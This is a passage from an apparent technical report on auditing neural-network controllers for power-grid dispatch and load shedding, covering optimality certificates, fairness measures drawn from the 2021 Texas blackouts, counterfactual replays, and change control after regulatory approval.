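4. Otherwise, run a conventional solver and return its answer.

Every dispatch this procedure produces is within the tolerance, even when demand is unlike anything in the training data. Unusual demand may lead to poor predictions, but these widen the proved gap, and the solver takes over when the gap exceeds the tolerance. A bad price also widens the gap, so it cannot make a bad dispatch pass. If the network had proposed the optimal dispatch with a price of $48, the proved gap would have been 2.3 per cent and the solver would have run unnecessarily, using some extra computing time.

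The researchers tested the method on three models of the European grid, with 240,000 new cases for each. The table shows how many times faster the method was than the solver alone, using networks trained for a tolerance of 1 per cent.

| Grid | Tolerance 0.5% | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 buses | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 buses | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 buses | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

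On the largest grid, a speed-up of 925 cuts the solver's 711 seconds per dispatch to about 0.77, of which the networks take 0.64. Over all 240,000 dispatches, the remaining 0.13 seconds each adds up to enough time for the solver to handle only about 40 cases of average difficulty, so nearly all the dispatches passed the check at 1 per cent. These networks did badly at 0.5 per cent because their training did not reward reducing a gap already below 1 per cent. Networks trained without that target were 82 to 168 times faster than the solver at 0.5 per cent. A regulator should therefore set the tolerance before the company trains its networks.

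The comparison assumes that the solver's 24 processors share the work perfectly, which favours the solver. Even if every prediction in a batch of this size failed the check, falling back to the solver would take less than a second longer than using the solver alone. Conventional solvers also produce prices as a by-product, so an auditor can check their dispatch in the same way.

*Loop-OPF* (2026) describes a learned method with a different guarantee. The method repeats a calculation until the result stops changing, and that final result is always optimal for the linear model. Training affects only how quickly the method reaches it. The guarantee applies only if the result stops changing, so an auditor should still compute the floor, using the prices that the method returns with the dispatch.

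### Searching for the worst case in advance

The alternative to checking each dispatch is to find the largest possible gap between the network's cost and the best possible cost before anyone approves the network. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, search for the demand that maximises this gap. The best possible cost is itself the answer to an optimisation problem, so the search contains one problem inside another. They handle this by having the computer choose both the demand and a rival dispatch, which only has to be a permitted one. For any given demand, the gap is largest when the rival is cheapest, so maximising the gap also finds the cheapest rival.

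They applied this to networks whose outputs always balance supply and demand. Each load could vary by 5 per cent, on top of a common variation in total demand. The worst case depends heavily on the operating domain. On a grid with 118 buses, the largest excess cost rose from $6,217 an hour with no common variation to $69,109 an hour with a common variation of up to 20 per cent.

On larger grids the search often ran out of time. With 300 buses and a common variation of up to 5 per cent, it took almost three hours to prove that the worst excess was about $651,000 an hour. At 10 per cent it had not finished after six hours. By then it had found a worst case of about $597,000 and proved a ceiling of $3.8 million. The true worst case must be at least about $651,000, because the wider range includes the narrower one. With 1,354 buses and a variation of 20 per cent, the ceiling was $236 million,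 about 400 times the worst case that anyone had found.

Klamkin and colleagues, who cite this research for the worst-case gaps above 100 per cent, argue that screening networks this way is too pessimistic. Their criticism is fair where a fallback is available, because a network that is terrible for one demand in a million can still be useful if the solver handles that demand. The search is still useful for finding where a network is weak, and for controllers that have no time to run a solver.

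### What the certificate takes for granted

The operator supplies the numbers for the check, and if they are false, even a correct proof doesn't establish the true gap. Suppose the operator reports that A could produce only 80 MW. The network dispatches 80 MW from A and 70 MW from B, which costs $5,100 an hour. A price of $50 gives a floor of 50 × 150 − 30 × 80 = $5,100, so the proved gap is zero. If A could really have produced 100 MW, the dispatch cost $600 an hour too much and the true gap was 13.3 per cent. The auditor should compare the operator's file with the stations' own declarations and with meter readings.

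The objective also needs checking. In the study by Klamkin and colleagues, the penalty for overloading a line is 150,000 per unit. If a unit is again 100 MW, that is $1,500 per megawatt. If moving 100 MW of production from A to B takes only 1 MW off an overloaded line, the move costs an extra $3,000 an hour and saves only $1,500 in penalties. The cheapest answer is then to leave the line overloaded, and the certificate would confirm that answer as optimal.

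An allocation can also overload lines and still be within the tolerance. On a grid where dispatch costs $5 million an hour, a tolerance of 1 per cent is $50,000, enough to cover 33 MW of overload. An auditor should calculate the flow on every line separately and list the overloads, however small the gap.

A tolerance also leaves room for favouritism. On the two-station grid, 2 per cent of the optimal cost is $90 an hour, and each megawatt moved from A to B adds $30 an hour. If its prices are good enough, a network could give B 3 MW too much in every hour of the year and still pass every check. B would sell 6 per cent more electricity, and customers would pay about $788,000 a year more. A regulator can catch this by adding up the gaps over time and checking which stations gain from them.

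Finally, the certificate covers a single moment. In the earlier example, station A supplied all 90 MW of the grid's demand, although B could not start quickly enough if A suffered a common fault. That dispatch is the cheapest available, so its gap is zero. The auditor can detect the danger only if the programme includes limits on how fast stations can change their output and a requirement that the grid survive the fault.

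### The physics that the linear model leaves out

The linear model ignores the power lost in lines, changes in voltage, and reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains voltages but does no useful work. A dispatch from this model never works on a real grid exactly as calculated, so operators adjust it. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) estimated the smallest adjustment that would make such dispatches work on a standard collection of test grids. On average, operators would have to change the output of stations with 15.6 per cent of total capacity, and the adjusted dispatch would cost 1.10 per cent more than the best dispatch under the full physics.

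They did not test learned models, but a learned dispatch that passes a 1 per cent check on the linear model will also need correcting, and the correction may cost about as much as the whole tolerance. A conventional solver that uses the same model has the same weakness. In either case, the auditor should examine the instructions that the stations received as well as the certified dispatch.

A floor under the full alternating-current problem is harder to obtain. At given prices, an auditor of the linear model can work out the lowest cost one station at a time. The alternating-current equations multiply voltages together, which makes the problem non-convex: a solver can reach a dispatch that beats all its neighbours while a cheaper one exists elsewhere. Researchers get round this with a relaxation, an easier problem that permits everything the real one permits and more. For example, for a line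 between buses *i* and *j*, the equations require

*w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ = *c*² + *s*²,

where *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ are the squared voltages at the two ends, and *c* and *s* depend on the voltages and the angle between them. A common relaxation replaces the equals sign with ≥. Every real operating state still satisfies the looser condition, so the cheapest relaxed state costs no more than the cheapest real one. Any floor under the relaxed problem is therefore a floor under the real problem.

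Rafiei and Chevalier (2026), in *Activate the Dual Cones*, calculate such floors for grids with up to 1,354 buses and have released their code. They change the equations slightly to keep the solver stable, but this can push its answer above the true minimum, so that it is no longer a floor. A final step corrects the prices and recalculates the floor in less than a millisecond. An auditor should insist on a step like this, because the solver's answer alone is not a proof. With the better of the two solvers they tried, the floors matched the best value of the relaxed problem to within 0.00 per cent. That figure excludes the gap between the relaxed problem and the real one.

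The gap can be larger than a regulator would like. An, Crozier and Dey (2026), in *Strengthening AC optimal power flow relaxation through offline bound tightening*, tightened the relaxation and still had an average gap of 3.80 per cent. A version about 272 times faster, which does most of the computation in advance, had an average gap of 4.32 per cent. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, even a perfect dispatch could often fail the check. Running a solver would not settle whether a dispatch is the best one either, because the usual solvers for this problem do not prove that their answers are the best.

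Using the relaxed solution as a dispatch is also unsafe. In *Enhancing Power Systems Transmission Adequacy via Optimal BESS Siting and Sizing* (2026), the relaxed solution satisfied the original equation for losses to within about a millionth of a unit, but the grid could not physically have operated in that state. The auditor should take only the floor from the relaxation.

Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence Through Conformal Prediction*, suggest narrowing loose bounds with statistics. Suppose an auditor solves 1,000 past cases exactly and finds that the optimum was at least $60 above the floor in 95 per cent of them. The auditor could then raise a floor of $4,400 to $4,460, and the new floor would hold with a probability of about 95 per cent. This is reasonable for planning studies. But the probability is an average over cases like the past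 ones, and an emergency may fall in the other 5 per cent or be unlike any past case. For decisions that affect who has electricity, a regulator should accept only the proved floor.

### How outsiders check dispatch today

New Zealand already lets outsiders check the dispatch that a conventional solver produces. Transpower's *Software specifications* include a full mathematical description of SPD, the program the system operator uses to set dispatch and prices. Auditors test the software against these specifications. The regulator, the Electricity Authority, maintains a replica called vSPD and publishes its code. The consultancy Robinson Bowmaker Paul tested whether the replica's results complied with the specifications (*vSPD audit opinion*, 2019). Companies in the market and independent analysts use vSPD to reproduce and study market outcomes.

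They also need the inputs. Electricity Authority's *New vectorised scheduling, pricing and dispatch model* announced plans for a daily file with all the SPD data that go into final prices. The regulator has to modify the replica whenever Transpower changes the original, as Electricity Authority's *staying up to date with vspd versions* explains.

In Australia, outsiders have less information. For *NEMDE Approximation*, the developer akxen had to infer parts of the national dispatch engine from public documents, and could not validate the result because the engine's mathematical formulation is not public. However, historical input and output files are available. Nempy, an open-source model of the Australian market, uses them to recreate past dispatch in about 2.5 seconds per interval with a free solver. At that rate, one computer could repeat a year of five-minute decisions in just over three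 days.

Re-solving takes so little computation that an outsider who trusts a solver does not need a certificate to check ordinary dispatch. A replica should reproduce a conventional solver's dispatch almost exactly, so any noticeable difference is suspicious. But a network's dispatch can differ from the replica's and still be within the approved tolerance, for example with 97 MW from A and 53 MW from B instead of 100 and 50. To check a network, the outsider should therefore compare the costs of the two dispatches, and check the limits separately.

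Learned models may also be used earlier in the calculation. EPOC's *Modernising Electricity Pricing and Dispatch*, a New Zealand research proposal, includes a machine-learning model to replace the tool that determines risk levels for scheduling reserves, the spare capacity that covers a sudden failure. If an operator adopted such a model, the replica and the certificate would both use its output without checking it, so a dispatch could be provably optimal for a reserve requirement that was far too low.

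Anyone who wants to check a dispatch outside these two markets will probably struggle to get the data. *PGLearn* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) reports that regulations restrict the sharing of real grid data, and that public records of demand are not detailed enough to set up the full problem. Even so, an outsider can prove a floor on the cost without knowing every limit. Leaving out a limit can only make the best dispatch look cheaper, so the floor remains valid, though it may be lower.

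Suppose station A can send out its power only over a line that carries 90 MW. The cheapest dispatch is then 90 MW from A and 60 MW from B, which costs $4,800. An auditor who knows about the line can add a price of $30 for each megawatt of its capacity and prove that no dispatch costs less than 50 × 150 − 30 × 90 = $4,800. A resident who doesn't know about the line can still prove that no dispatch costs less than $4,500. The resident would then know that line limits, waste or some other cause explains the remaining $300, and could ask the regulator which.

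| Data | What it is for | What an outsider can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The dispatch sent to the stations | Calculating the actual cost | Prove a floor, but have nothing to compare with it |
| Each station's costs or offers | Calculating the cost and the floor | Nothing useful |
| Demand at every point | Calculating flows on the lines | Use total demand, which gives a floor without line limits |
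| Each station's available output | Checking limits and calculating the floor | Use its maximum capacity, which gives a lower floor |
| Line limits, and how each station affects each line | Finding overloads and raising the floor | Prove a floor that ignores congestion |
| Penalties for overloads and unserved demand | Checking what the controller tried to achieve | Check fuel costs only |
| The predicted prices | Proving the floor quickly | Choose other prices, or run a solver |

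Some of these data would also help an attacker, so how much of them to publish is a separate decision.

### What it proves about a shortage

Suppose station B fails and the operator has to shed 50 MW. The penalty is $10,000 for every megawatt of unserved demand in any district, and no line is full. A's output costs $2,000 and the penalties come to $500,000, so the total is $502,000. With a price of $10,000, the floor is

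10,000 × 150 − 9,980 × 100 = $502,000.

Because the penalties for North, Centre and South are equal, every way the operator could divide the cut among them has the same total cost and a proved gap of zero. If a small difference in line losses made one split slightly cheaper, the others would still be well within a 2 per cent tolerance.

The certificate proves that a 50 MW shortage was unavoidable, if the inputs are correct. Residents have good reason to want this proof after a blackout, but a percentage tolerance weakens it. If the network ran A at 99 MW and shed 51 MW, the total would be $511,980, which is 1.99 per cent above the floor. The dispatch would pass, although it cut off 1 MW of demand unnecessarily. The regulator should therefore set the tolerance for shortages in megawatts of unserved demand.

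Conventional dispatch also has to handle ties. According to the Electricity Authority's *Updates to the vectorised scheduling, pricing and dispatch model*, a new tie-breaking method was due to go into SPD on 23 June 2026. A controller that sheds load also needs a written rule for ties, and an auditor has to check separately, over many shortages, whether the controller follows that rule.

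## Checking who bears shortages across many decisions

A controller can treat South unfairly for years without making one decision that an auditor could fault. When station B fails and the grid is 50 MW short, the controller has to cut power somewhere, and South is as reasonable a place to start as North or Centre. If a one-dollar difference in line losses breaks every tie against South, each decision still respects every limit and passes the near-optimality check. The unfairness appears only in the totals, so the auditor has to collect the decisions from the logs and add up the cuts to South, North and Centre.

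### The Texas blackouts of February 2021

Researchers have tried to check who bore the shortages in Texas, where power stations failed in record cold and the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off customers to save the grid. The utilities decided which circuits to switch off, and no learned controller was involved. ERCOT intended each cut to last 45 minutes, but some Texans had no power for days (Texas Tribune, 2021).

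The utilities serving Houston and San Antonio declined to break down outages by neighbourhood. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah, 2023) instead estimated them from satellite images of the state at night. Shah's team compared the brightness of each 450-metre square on four storm nights with its normal level over the previous year, after correcting for cloud, moonlight and snow. They counted a square as blacked out if its light fell more than 1.6 standard deviations below normal. According to voltage sensors in Houston, 89 per cent of the areas that the method marked as dark had lost power, but the method missed 27 per cent of the areas that lost power.

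In the neighbourhoods with the highest share of minority residents, 33 per cent of people lost power, against 18 to 19 per cent in predominantly white ones. Other researchers also found a gap. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* used falls in human activity to identify the 106 hardest-hit of the 786 census tracts in Harris County, which includes Houston. The median share of Black residents was 20 per cent in those tracts and 12 per cent in the county. Grineski, Collins and colleagues, in *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages*, surveyed 753 Texans by telephone and found that Black respondents, tenants and people with children reported longer outages. The size of the gap is less certain. UMass Amherst publicised an early version of the satellite analysis with a far wider gap, 47 per cent against 11.

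The studies disagree about income. In Harris County, the hardest-hit tracts had a median household income of $40,853, below the county's $56,429. In the satellite data for the whole state, 22 to 24 per cent of people lost power in every income group. But when Shah's team held ethnicity and location constant, the odds of losing power rose by 7.8 per cent for every extra $10,000 of income. This pattern might not show in the raw figures if minority neighbourhoods, which lost power more often, also tended to be poorer. The studies also measured different things, since the Harris County one looked only at the worst-hit tracts. With both methods, people leaving home can look like a power cut.

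None of this establishes why minority neighbourhoods fared worse. Shah's team suggests possible causes, including failures of power stations and transmission lines, poorly maintained local lines, and the utilities' choice of circuits. Outsiders can use satellite data to find which neighbourhoods fared worse without the operator's help, but they need the switching records to trace that pattern to a decision.

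### How a neutral rule shifts the burden

Utilities avoid cutting circuits that supply hospitals and emergency call centres. The rule is not based on income or ethnicity, but a circuit that supplies a hospital usually supplies its neighbours too. An energy consultant quoted in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021) calls these neighbours "noncritical customers who are essentially freeloading", and says that areas without critical sites tend to have more low-income residents.

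For example, when the operator protected only Centre's 20 MW hospital, every other customer lost 38.5 per cent of their supply. If the hospital shares its circuit with 15 MW of homes and shops, they are protected too. The operator must then spread the 50 MW cut over the remaining 115 MW of demand, and everyone without protection loses 43.5 per cent. North's cut rises from 23.1 to 26.1 MW and South's from 15.4 to 17.4 MW, while Centre's falls from 11.5 to 6.5 MW.

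Skibell and Lee obtained figures for Austin by postal district on the morning of 16 February. In two districts of East Austin, historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents, 62 and 77 per cent of customers had no power, compared with 8 per cent in neighbouring downtown. But in some wealthy suburbs 89 per cent or more had no power, and across the utility's whole area there was no statistically significant link between income and outages. Protected circuits explain only part of the gap by ethnicity, since in the satellite study having a critical site nearby reduced the odds of losing power by only about 16 per cent.

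ERCOT also ordered cuts so large that many utilities could not rotate them at all. Smaller circuits would let utilities exempt a hospital from cuts without exempting the streets around it. A learned controller that uses the existing circuits and list of protected sites will reproduce their effects, however fairly it chooses among the remaining circuits.

### Measuring the burden

To compare districts, an auditor needs measures fixed before anyone has seen the results. Three are easy to compute from logs:

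- **Unserved energy per person** is the energy a district went without, divided by its population.
- **Share of cuts against share of load** is a ratio, and 1 means that the district took its proportional share.
- **The worst-off district's service** is the lowest percentage of demand that any district received.

Suppose the two-station grid has ten emergencies, each with a constant shortage of 50 MW for 24 hours. The operator cuts power to five 10 MW blocks at a time, for three hours each, which makes 40 cuts per emergency and 400 in all. North has 50,000 residents, and Centre and South have 60,000 each.

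| District | Share of load | Cuts | Share of cuts ÷ share of load | Demand served | Unserved energy per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40.0% | 150 | 0.94 | 68.8% | 90 kWh |
| Centre | 33.3% | 110 | 0.83 | 72.5% | 55 kWh |
| South | 26.7% | 140 | 1.31 | 56.3% | 70 kWh |

South is worst off by two measures and North by the third. North's residents lose the most energy per person because they use the most, and they would still lose the most under strict rotation. A company allowed to choose its measure after seeing the results could therefore report that South did better than North.

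Researchers often condense such figures into one number. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, use a version of the Gini index, which adds up the differences between every pair and divides by the total and by one less than the number of districts. It is 0 when all are equal and 1 when one district bears everything. For the percentages of demand unserved, 31.25, 27.5 and 43.75, it is

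(3.75 + 12.5 + 16.25) / (2 × 102.5) = 0.16.

The index would be the same if Centre and South swapped places, so it can't identify who bears the burden. Totals also ignore timing. Seventeen separate one-hour cuts leave as much demand unserved as one 17-hour blackout if demand is constant, but a house stays much warmer through the short cuts. The auditor should add the longest continuous cut to the list and repeat all the measures for individual blocks of customers.

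### What fairness costs

Sharing a shortage more evenly can reduce the total demand served. Researchers call this loss the price of fairness. According to *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, few studies of local grids report it.

In *Restoring Power Fairly*, Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026) compared repair plans for the day after a disaster on a 33-bus test grid, with six lines down and ten workers to repair them. The cheapest plan leaves one small area without power for 17 hours. A plan that does as much as possible for the worst-served customers reduces this to 10 hours but serves 5.8 per cent less demand overall. It costs 52 per cent more, because the researchers value each unserved megawatt-hour at $2,000 and each supplied one at $73. A company that opposed the fairer plan could quote the 52 per cent figure and a supporter the 5.8 per cent figure, so an auditor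 should ask for both.

Serving less demand did not always help the worst-served customers. One intermediate setting served 9.7 per cent less demand than the cheapest plan, but left those customers no better off than the plan that served 5.8 per cent less. A company should therefore try several settings before it reports that a fairer plan would reduce service too much.

A badly chosen measure of fairness can greatly increase the total shortage. In *Sharing the Load*, Kody, West and Molzahn (2022) simulated ten days on which a grid operator switches off power lines to avoid starting wildfires. With no fairness rule, 13.7 per cent of demand went unserved. When the program penalised cuts in places that had already lost power, the cuts spread more evenly and the figure rose only to 14.7 per cent. But when it minimised the difference between the most and least affected places, 43.7 per cent went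 unserved. The researchers suspect that the program cut some customers unnecessarily to bring them level with the rest. A regulator who adopts a measure of equality should also limit the total cut.

Giving some customers priority does not make the sharing fairer either. Sundar and colleagues doubled the weight of two of the ten loads on a test grid across 9,765 combinations of damaged lines. The cuts moved to other loads, and the average Gini index fell only from 0.86 to 0.85.

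### Learned controllers with fairness built in

*Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* shows how a neural network can help apply fairness limits quickly. The network predicts which limits the best solution will reach exactly, and ordinary code then solves linear equations to find the cuts. On a 73-bus grid, solving the equations took 0.0003 seconds instead of about six. The network was right about 99.46 per cent of the limits that varied. Its errors came mainly from having too few examples of some patterns of reached limits, and the pattern can change just as a fairness limit starts to matter. The company should therefore check the final cuts against every fairness limit and use a solver if they break one.

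Auditors should also check the limits that the program places on cuts. One limit multiplies each place's percentage cut by a score for a feature such as disability or minority status, adds up the results and caps the total. If South scores 0.9 and the cap is 0.5, a controller could cut half of South's supply and no other place's, because 0.5 × 0.9 is 0.45, which is below the cap. The program's other limits may prevent this, but an auditor should not accept the cap alone as evidence of equal treatment.

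Traffic signals divide green time thousands of times a day, so evidence accumulates quickly. Fairness has received little attention there too. In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 studies of learned controllers for several junctions and found only two whose rewards counted road users other than vehicles. Their controller is penalised for each delayed person, including pedestrians and bus passengers, so delaying a full bus adds a larger penalty than delaying a car with one occupant. In seven simulated Melbourne scenarios, it delayed fewer people than the alternatives.

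Minimising the number of people delayed can still leave a few waiting very long. Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, warn of extreme waits when controllers are optimised only for average speed or throughput. Some of the learned controllers listed in *FairSCOSCA* (2026) address this by measuring variation in waiting times, or in delay as a share of each journey. These measures compare travellers, so a city would also have to add up delays by neighbourhood to find out whether one neighbourhood waits longer than another.

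### Testing whether a pattern is chance

South took 140 of the 400 cuts, and its proportional share would have been 107. To test whether luck could explain this, treat each cut as an independent draw in which South has a probability of 0.267. The standard deviation of its total is then

√(400 × 0.267 × 0.733) = 8.8 cuts,

and South's excess of 33.3 cuts is *z* = 3.8 standard deviations. An excess this large would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 times.

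But the cuts are not independent. All 40 in one emergency share the same weather and the same broken equipment, so if the first few fall on South, later ones probably will too. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between cuts in the same emergency. With *m* cuts in each, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is

1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8,

and *z* falls to 3.8/√8.8 = 1.3. Chance would now produce such an excess about one time in ten. The 400 cuts contain only as much information as 45 independent ones.

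An auditor should not report this as evidence that the controller is fair. South still took 31 per cent more than its share, and there is too little evidence to rule out luck. If the imbalance continued, *z* would reach the usual threshold of 2 only after about 24 emergencies. Large emergencies are rare. According to slides from EESI, a US policy institute, operators in Texas cut up to about 20 gigawatts in 2021, while a major winter storm in 2026 led to only limited controlled cuts. The company would probably replace the controller long before the auditor had enough data.

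Auditors need much less evidence when the rule is precise. If the regulator has approved strict rotation among the 15 blocks, each block should have 26 or 27 of the 400 cuts, and South's four blocks should have between 104 and 108 in total. A total of 140 for South breaks the rule, whatever the value of *z*. The statistical test is necessary only when the rule leaves the controller free to choose which blocks to cut.

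### Replaying emergencies with one input changed

When auditors have few real emergencies to study, they can learn more from each one by replaying it. They first check that the controller reproduces its original cuts from the logged inputs, then change one input and run it again.

For example, the controller may receive the company's estimate of what an hour without power costs each district, based partly on local incomes. The auditor gives South the same figure as Centre and replays all ten emergencies. If South's cuts fall from 140 to 110, the estimate accounts for 30 of the 33 excess cuts. The emergencies are identical in both runs, so the weather cannot explain the difference. The regulator would still have to decide whether an input based on income is acceptable.

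The replay becomes less reliable after the first changed decision. If the controller now spares South at six o'clock and cuts North instead, the measurements recorded at nine o'clock no longer apply, because demand, voltages and the list of blocks already cut would have been different. The auditor can either compare only the first decision in each emergency, which leaves far fewer cuts to study, or use a simulator to calculate the later measurements and accept its errors.

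Replays can also miss discrimination through location. A controller that never receives income data makes the same decision whatever the auditor enters for income. It may still cut South's power because South lies at the end of a long line, and South may be poor. The auditor cannot test for this by moving South to the middle of the grid, because that would change its lines, losses and voltages at once and describe a grid that does not exist. A replay that finds no effect is therefore not a reason to dismiss an imbalance in the actual cuts.

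### Separating the controller's choice from the grid's limits

An operator accused of neglecting South can reply that the controller had no choice, and this is often partly true. Damaged lines may prevent power from reaching a district, and some circuits have no remote switches. In Sundar and colleagues' study, cutting every load by an equal amount was possible in only 634 of the 9,765 damage scenarios.

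The auditor can test the claim by comparing the controller's decision with the alternatives. For each emergency, a solver finds the smallest and largest cut that South could have taken without increasing the total cut or breaking a limit. If the two are equal, the grid's limits determined South's cut, but if they are far apart, the controller or its designers chose it.

Suppose storm damage limits the line into South to 25 MW. South needs 40 MW, so it must lose at least 15, which is more than its proportional share of the shortage, 13.3 MW. The fairest feasible division would cut South by 15 MW and take the remaining 35 MW from North and Centre. If the controller cut South by 22 MW, 7 MW of that cut was avoidable. The total of these avoidable cuts over many emergencies is a much better measure of the controller's behaviour than the total of the raw cuts.

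The 17-hour blackout in the study by Mao and colleagues can be divided in a similar way. Three areas started with no power, and reconnecting them took at least 20, 35 and 40 worker-hours. Ten workers need 9.5 hours to reconnect all three, and a repaired line returns to service at the start of the next hour, so one area had to wait ten hours whatever the order. The small area could have had power after four hours if the workers had started there. Its other 13 hours without power resulted from the plan's priorities, and at least seven of them were avoidable without making any other area wait more than ten hours.

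The operator supplies the list of feasible options and may have presented its own past choices as physical limits. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with each such limit relaxed. On the grid where Centre's hospital shares a circuit with 15 MW of homes and shops, proportional sharing appears to make a 26.1 MW cut in North unavoidable. If the hospital had its own circuit, North's cut would be 23.1 MW. The controller is not responsible for the extra 3 MW, but the company that laid out the circuits may be.

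## Keeping the audit valid after approval

If the hospital in Centre gets its own circuit, North's unavoidable cut falls from 26.1 to 23.1 MW. The audit's figures for avoidable cuts are then out of date, even though the model has not changed. An approval covers a particular model, grid and range of inputs. A change to any of these invalidates part of the evidence behind the approval, and an auditor who knows which part can avoid repeating the whole audit.

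### How an approval goes out of date

Retraining is the most obvious reason an audit stops being valid. When a company retrains its network on last winter's demand, nearly every weight changes, and the digital fingerprint of the installed file no longer matches the one in the approval. The auditor has to repeat every check that depended on the weights, including the proofs, the simulations and the replays of past shortages. This is necessary even if the new network has a lower average cost, because it could achieve that while cutting South's supply more often.

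Retraining also resets the operating record. A company that retrains every 30 days never collects more than 720 hours of experience with one network. Even if nothing fails in that time, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about one failure in 240 hours. The lowest safety integrity level requires a rate below one failure in 100,000 hours.

The equipment can change while the network stays the same. Suppose silt builds up until the reservoir's gates can release only 0.4 per step. The proof that the network's output is at least 0.6 at high levels is still correct, because it concerns only the weights, but the proof that the reservoir never overflows no longer holds, because the gates can't release that much. The fingerprint still matches, so the auditor has to detect the change from other evidence, such as measured levels that differ from the simulator's predictions or a change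 in the operator's equipment register. The closed-loop proofs and the simulations then need repeating with the new figures.

Inputs can also leave the approved domain. If a data centre opens in South, the district's demand might rise from 40 to 60 MW, but proofs that cover 60 to 100 per cent of the old demand apply there only up to 40 MW. Ordinary code can compare each input with its approved range, hand the decision to a conventional solver when any input is outside its range, and count how often this happens. If the count rises, the auditor knows that the company must extend its proofs and tests to the wider range. The code will not detect unusual combinations of inputs that are each within range.

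### Controlling a change

Suppose the company retrains its network to handle the data centre. A change-control procedure would have five steps:

1. Identify the exact version. The company records fingerprints of the weights, the surrounding code and the settings. It also records the processor and mathematical software, since two machines can round the same calculation differently.
2. Classify the change by what it can affect. This one alters both the weights and the range of inputs.
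3. List the proofs and tests to repeat, and set the pass marks before running them.
4. Have someone other than the developers approve the results. The regulator should approve anything that alters who loses power.
5. Keep a tested way back in case the new version misbehaves.

| Change | Limits on direct outputs | Safety over time | Simulation and trial | Division of shortages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
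| New weights | Prove again | Prove the facts about the network again | Repeat | Replay past shortages |
| New line, station or gate | Still valid | Prove again | Repeat | Recalculate the avoidable cuts |
| Wider range of inputs | Extend the proof | Extend the proof | Add new cases | Add new cases |
| New processor or mathematical software | Check the margin for rounding | Check the margin for rounding | Replay logged inputs and compare outputs | Still valid if the outputs match |
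| Permission to act without a person | Still valid | Prove for the new closed loop | Start with limited authority | Repeat, since operators' corrections affected earlier results |

The approval of a fallback controller can also go out of date. The old network is approved only up to 40 MW for South, so reinstalling it after the data centre opens would mean running it outside its approved range. A conventional solver with up-to-date limits would be a better fallback.

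Small updates may not need entirely new proofs. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) describes a method for proving how far the outputs of two similar networks can differ over a range of inputs. If the old network's output for a station never exceeds 74 MW and the new network's output never differs from it by more than 0.5 MW, the new output cannot exceed 74.5 MW.

*AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, a post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, lists several changes outside the model that should reopen an approval, including new permissions, new data connections and changes to when a person must approve an action. Removing an approval step can turn the model's advice into commands, even though its weights stay the same.

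### Approving updates in advance

Repeating the full procedure for every update would discourage companies from fixing known faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers avoid this repetition by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and install them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each.

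The FDA's 2024 version divides the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and calls for a clear link between each planned change and the methods that apply to it. Its examples include software for ventilator settings, so the FDA does not limit these plans to trivial devices.

A plan for a dispatch network might allow four retrainings a year on new demand data, with the same design and input ranges. Each version would have to pass the same output proofs and the regulator's current test scenarios. In replays of past shortages, no district's cut could change by more than one percentage point. This part of the FDA's approach should carry over well, because the company commits to the pass marks before it sees the results.

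The plan should also limit the number of attempts, since a defective network may eventually pass by luck. The company should report every attempt, including those it abandoned.

Other parts of the approach to medical devices are harder to apply to a power grid. A device maker can often release an update to a few hospitals first, but a country has only one national grid, so an update to its dispatch network cannot be staged in this way. Shadow operation and limited authority are partial substitutes, but neither provides much experience of shortages. A device maker also controls most of the changes to its product, whereas a dispatch network's approval can become out of date because other companies connect data centres and build lines. The network's supplier cannot list those changes in a plan in advance.

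The FDA expects a medical device to remain safe and effective across the groups of patients it is meant for, and a more accurate reading for one patient takes nothing from another. The biggest difference with grid control is that, in a shortage, every megawatt an update restores to North must come from Centre or South. A plan approved in advance should therefore never include changes to the division rule, the penalties or the list of protected sites.

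The EU AI Act also allows for planned changes, but with a weaker check. Under Article 43, when a system continues to learn after release, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. Providers of infrastructure systems carry out that assessment themselves, so a company could in effect approve its own future updates. Regulators should review such plans first, as the FDA does.

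### What American grid auditors found

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, audits grid companies against the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, security rules written by NERC. FERC has published a staff report on lessons from its 2026 audits. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the report came out on 13 October and covers several companies in the year to 30 September. Most of their arrangements met the mandatory requirements.

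One of the report's three lessons is about AI tools, which the auditors found increasingly embedded in networks that the CIP standards protect. Companies generally kept the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access to control systems and sensitive information. The report calls them "super intelligence" tools, though its examples are the ordinary assistants ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

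This is useful evidence that AI has reached protected parts of the grid, but the lesson covers only access, not whether the tools gave good advice. None of the named examples is a dispatch network. The audits are also confidential, so customers cannot find out whether their own utility was one of those with weaker controls.

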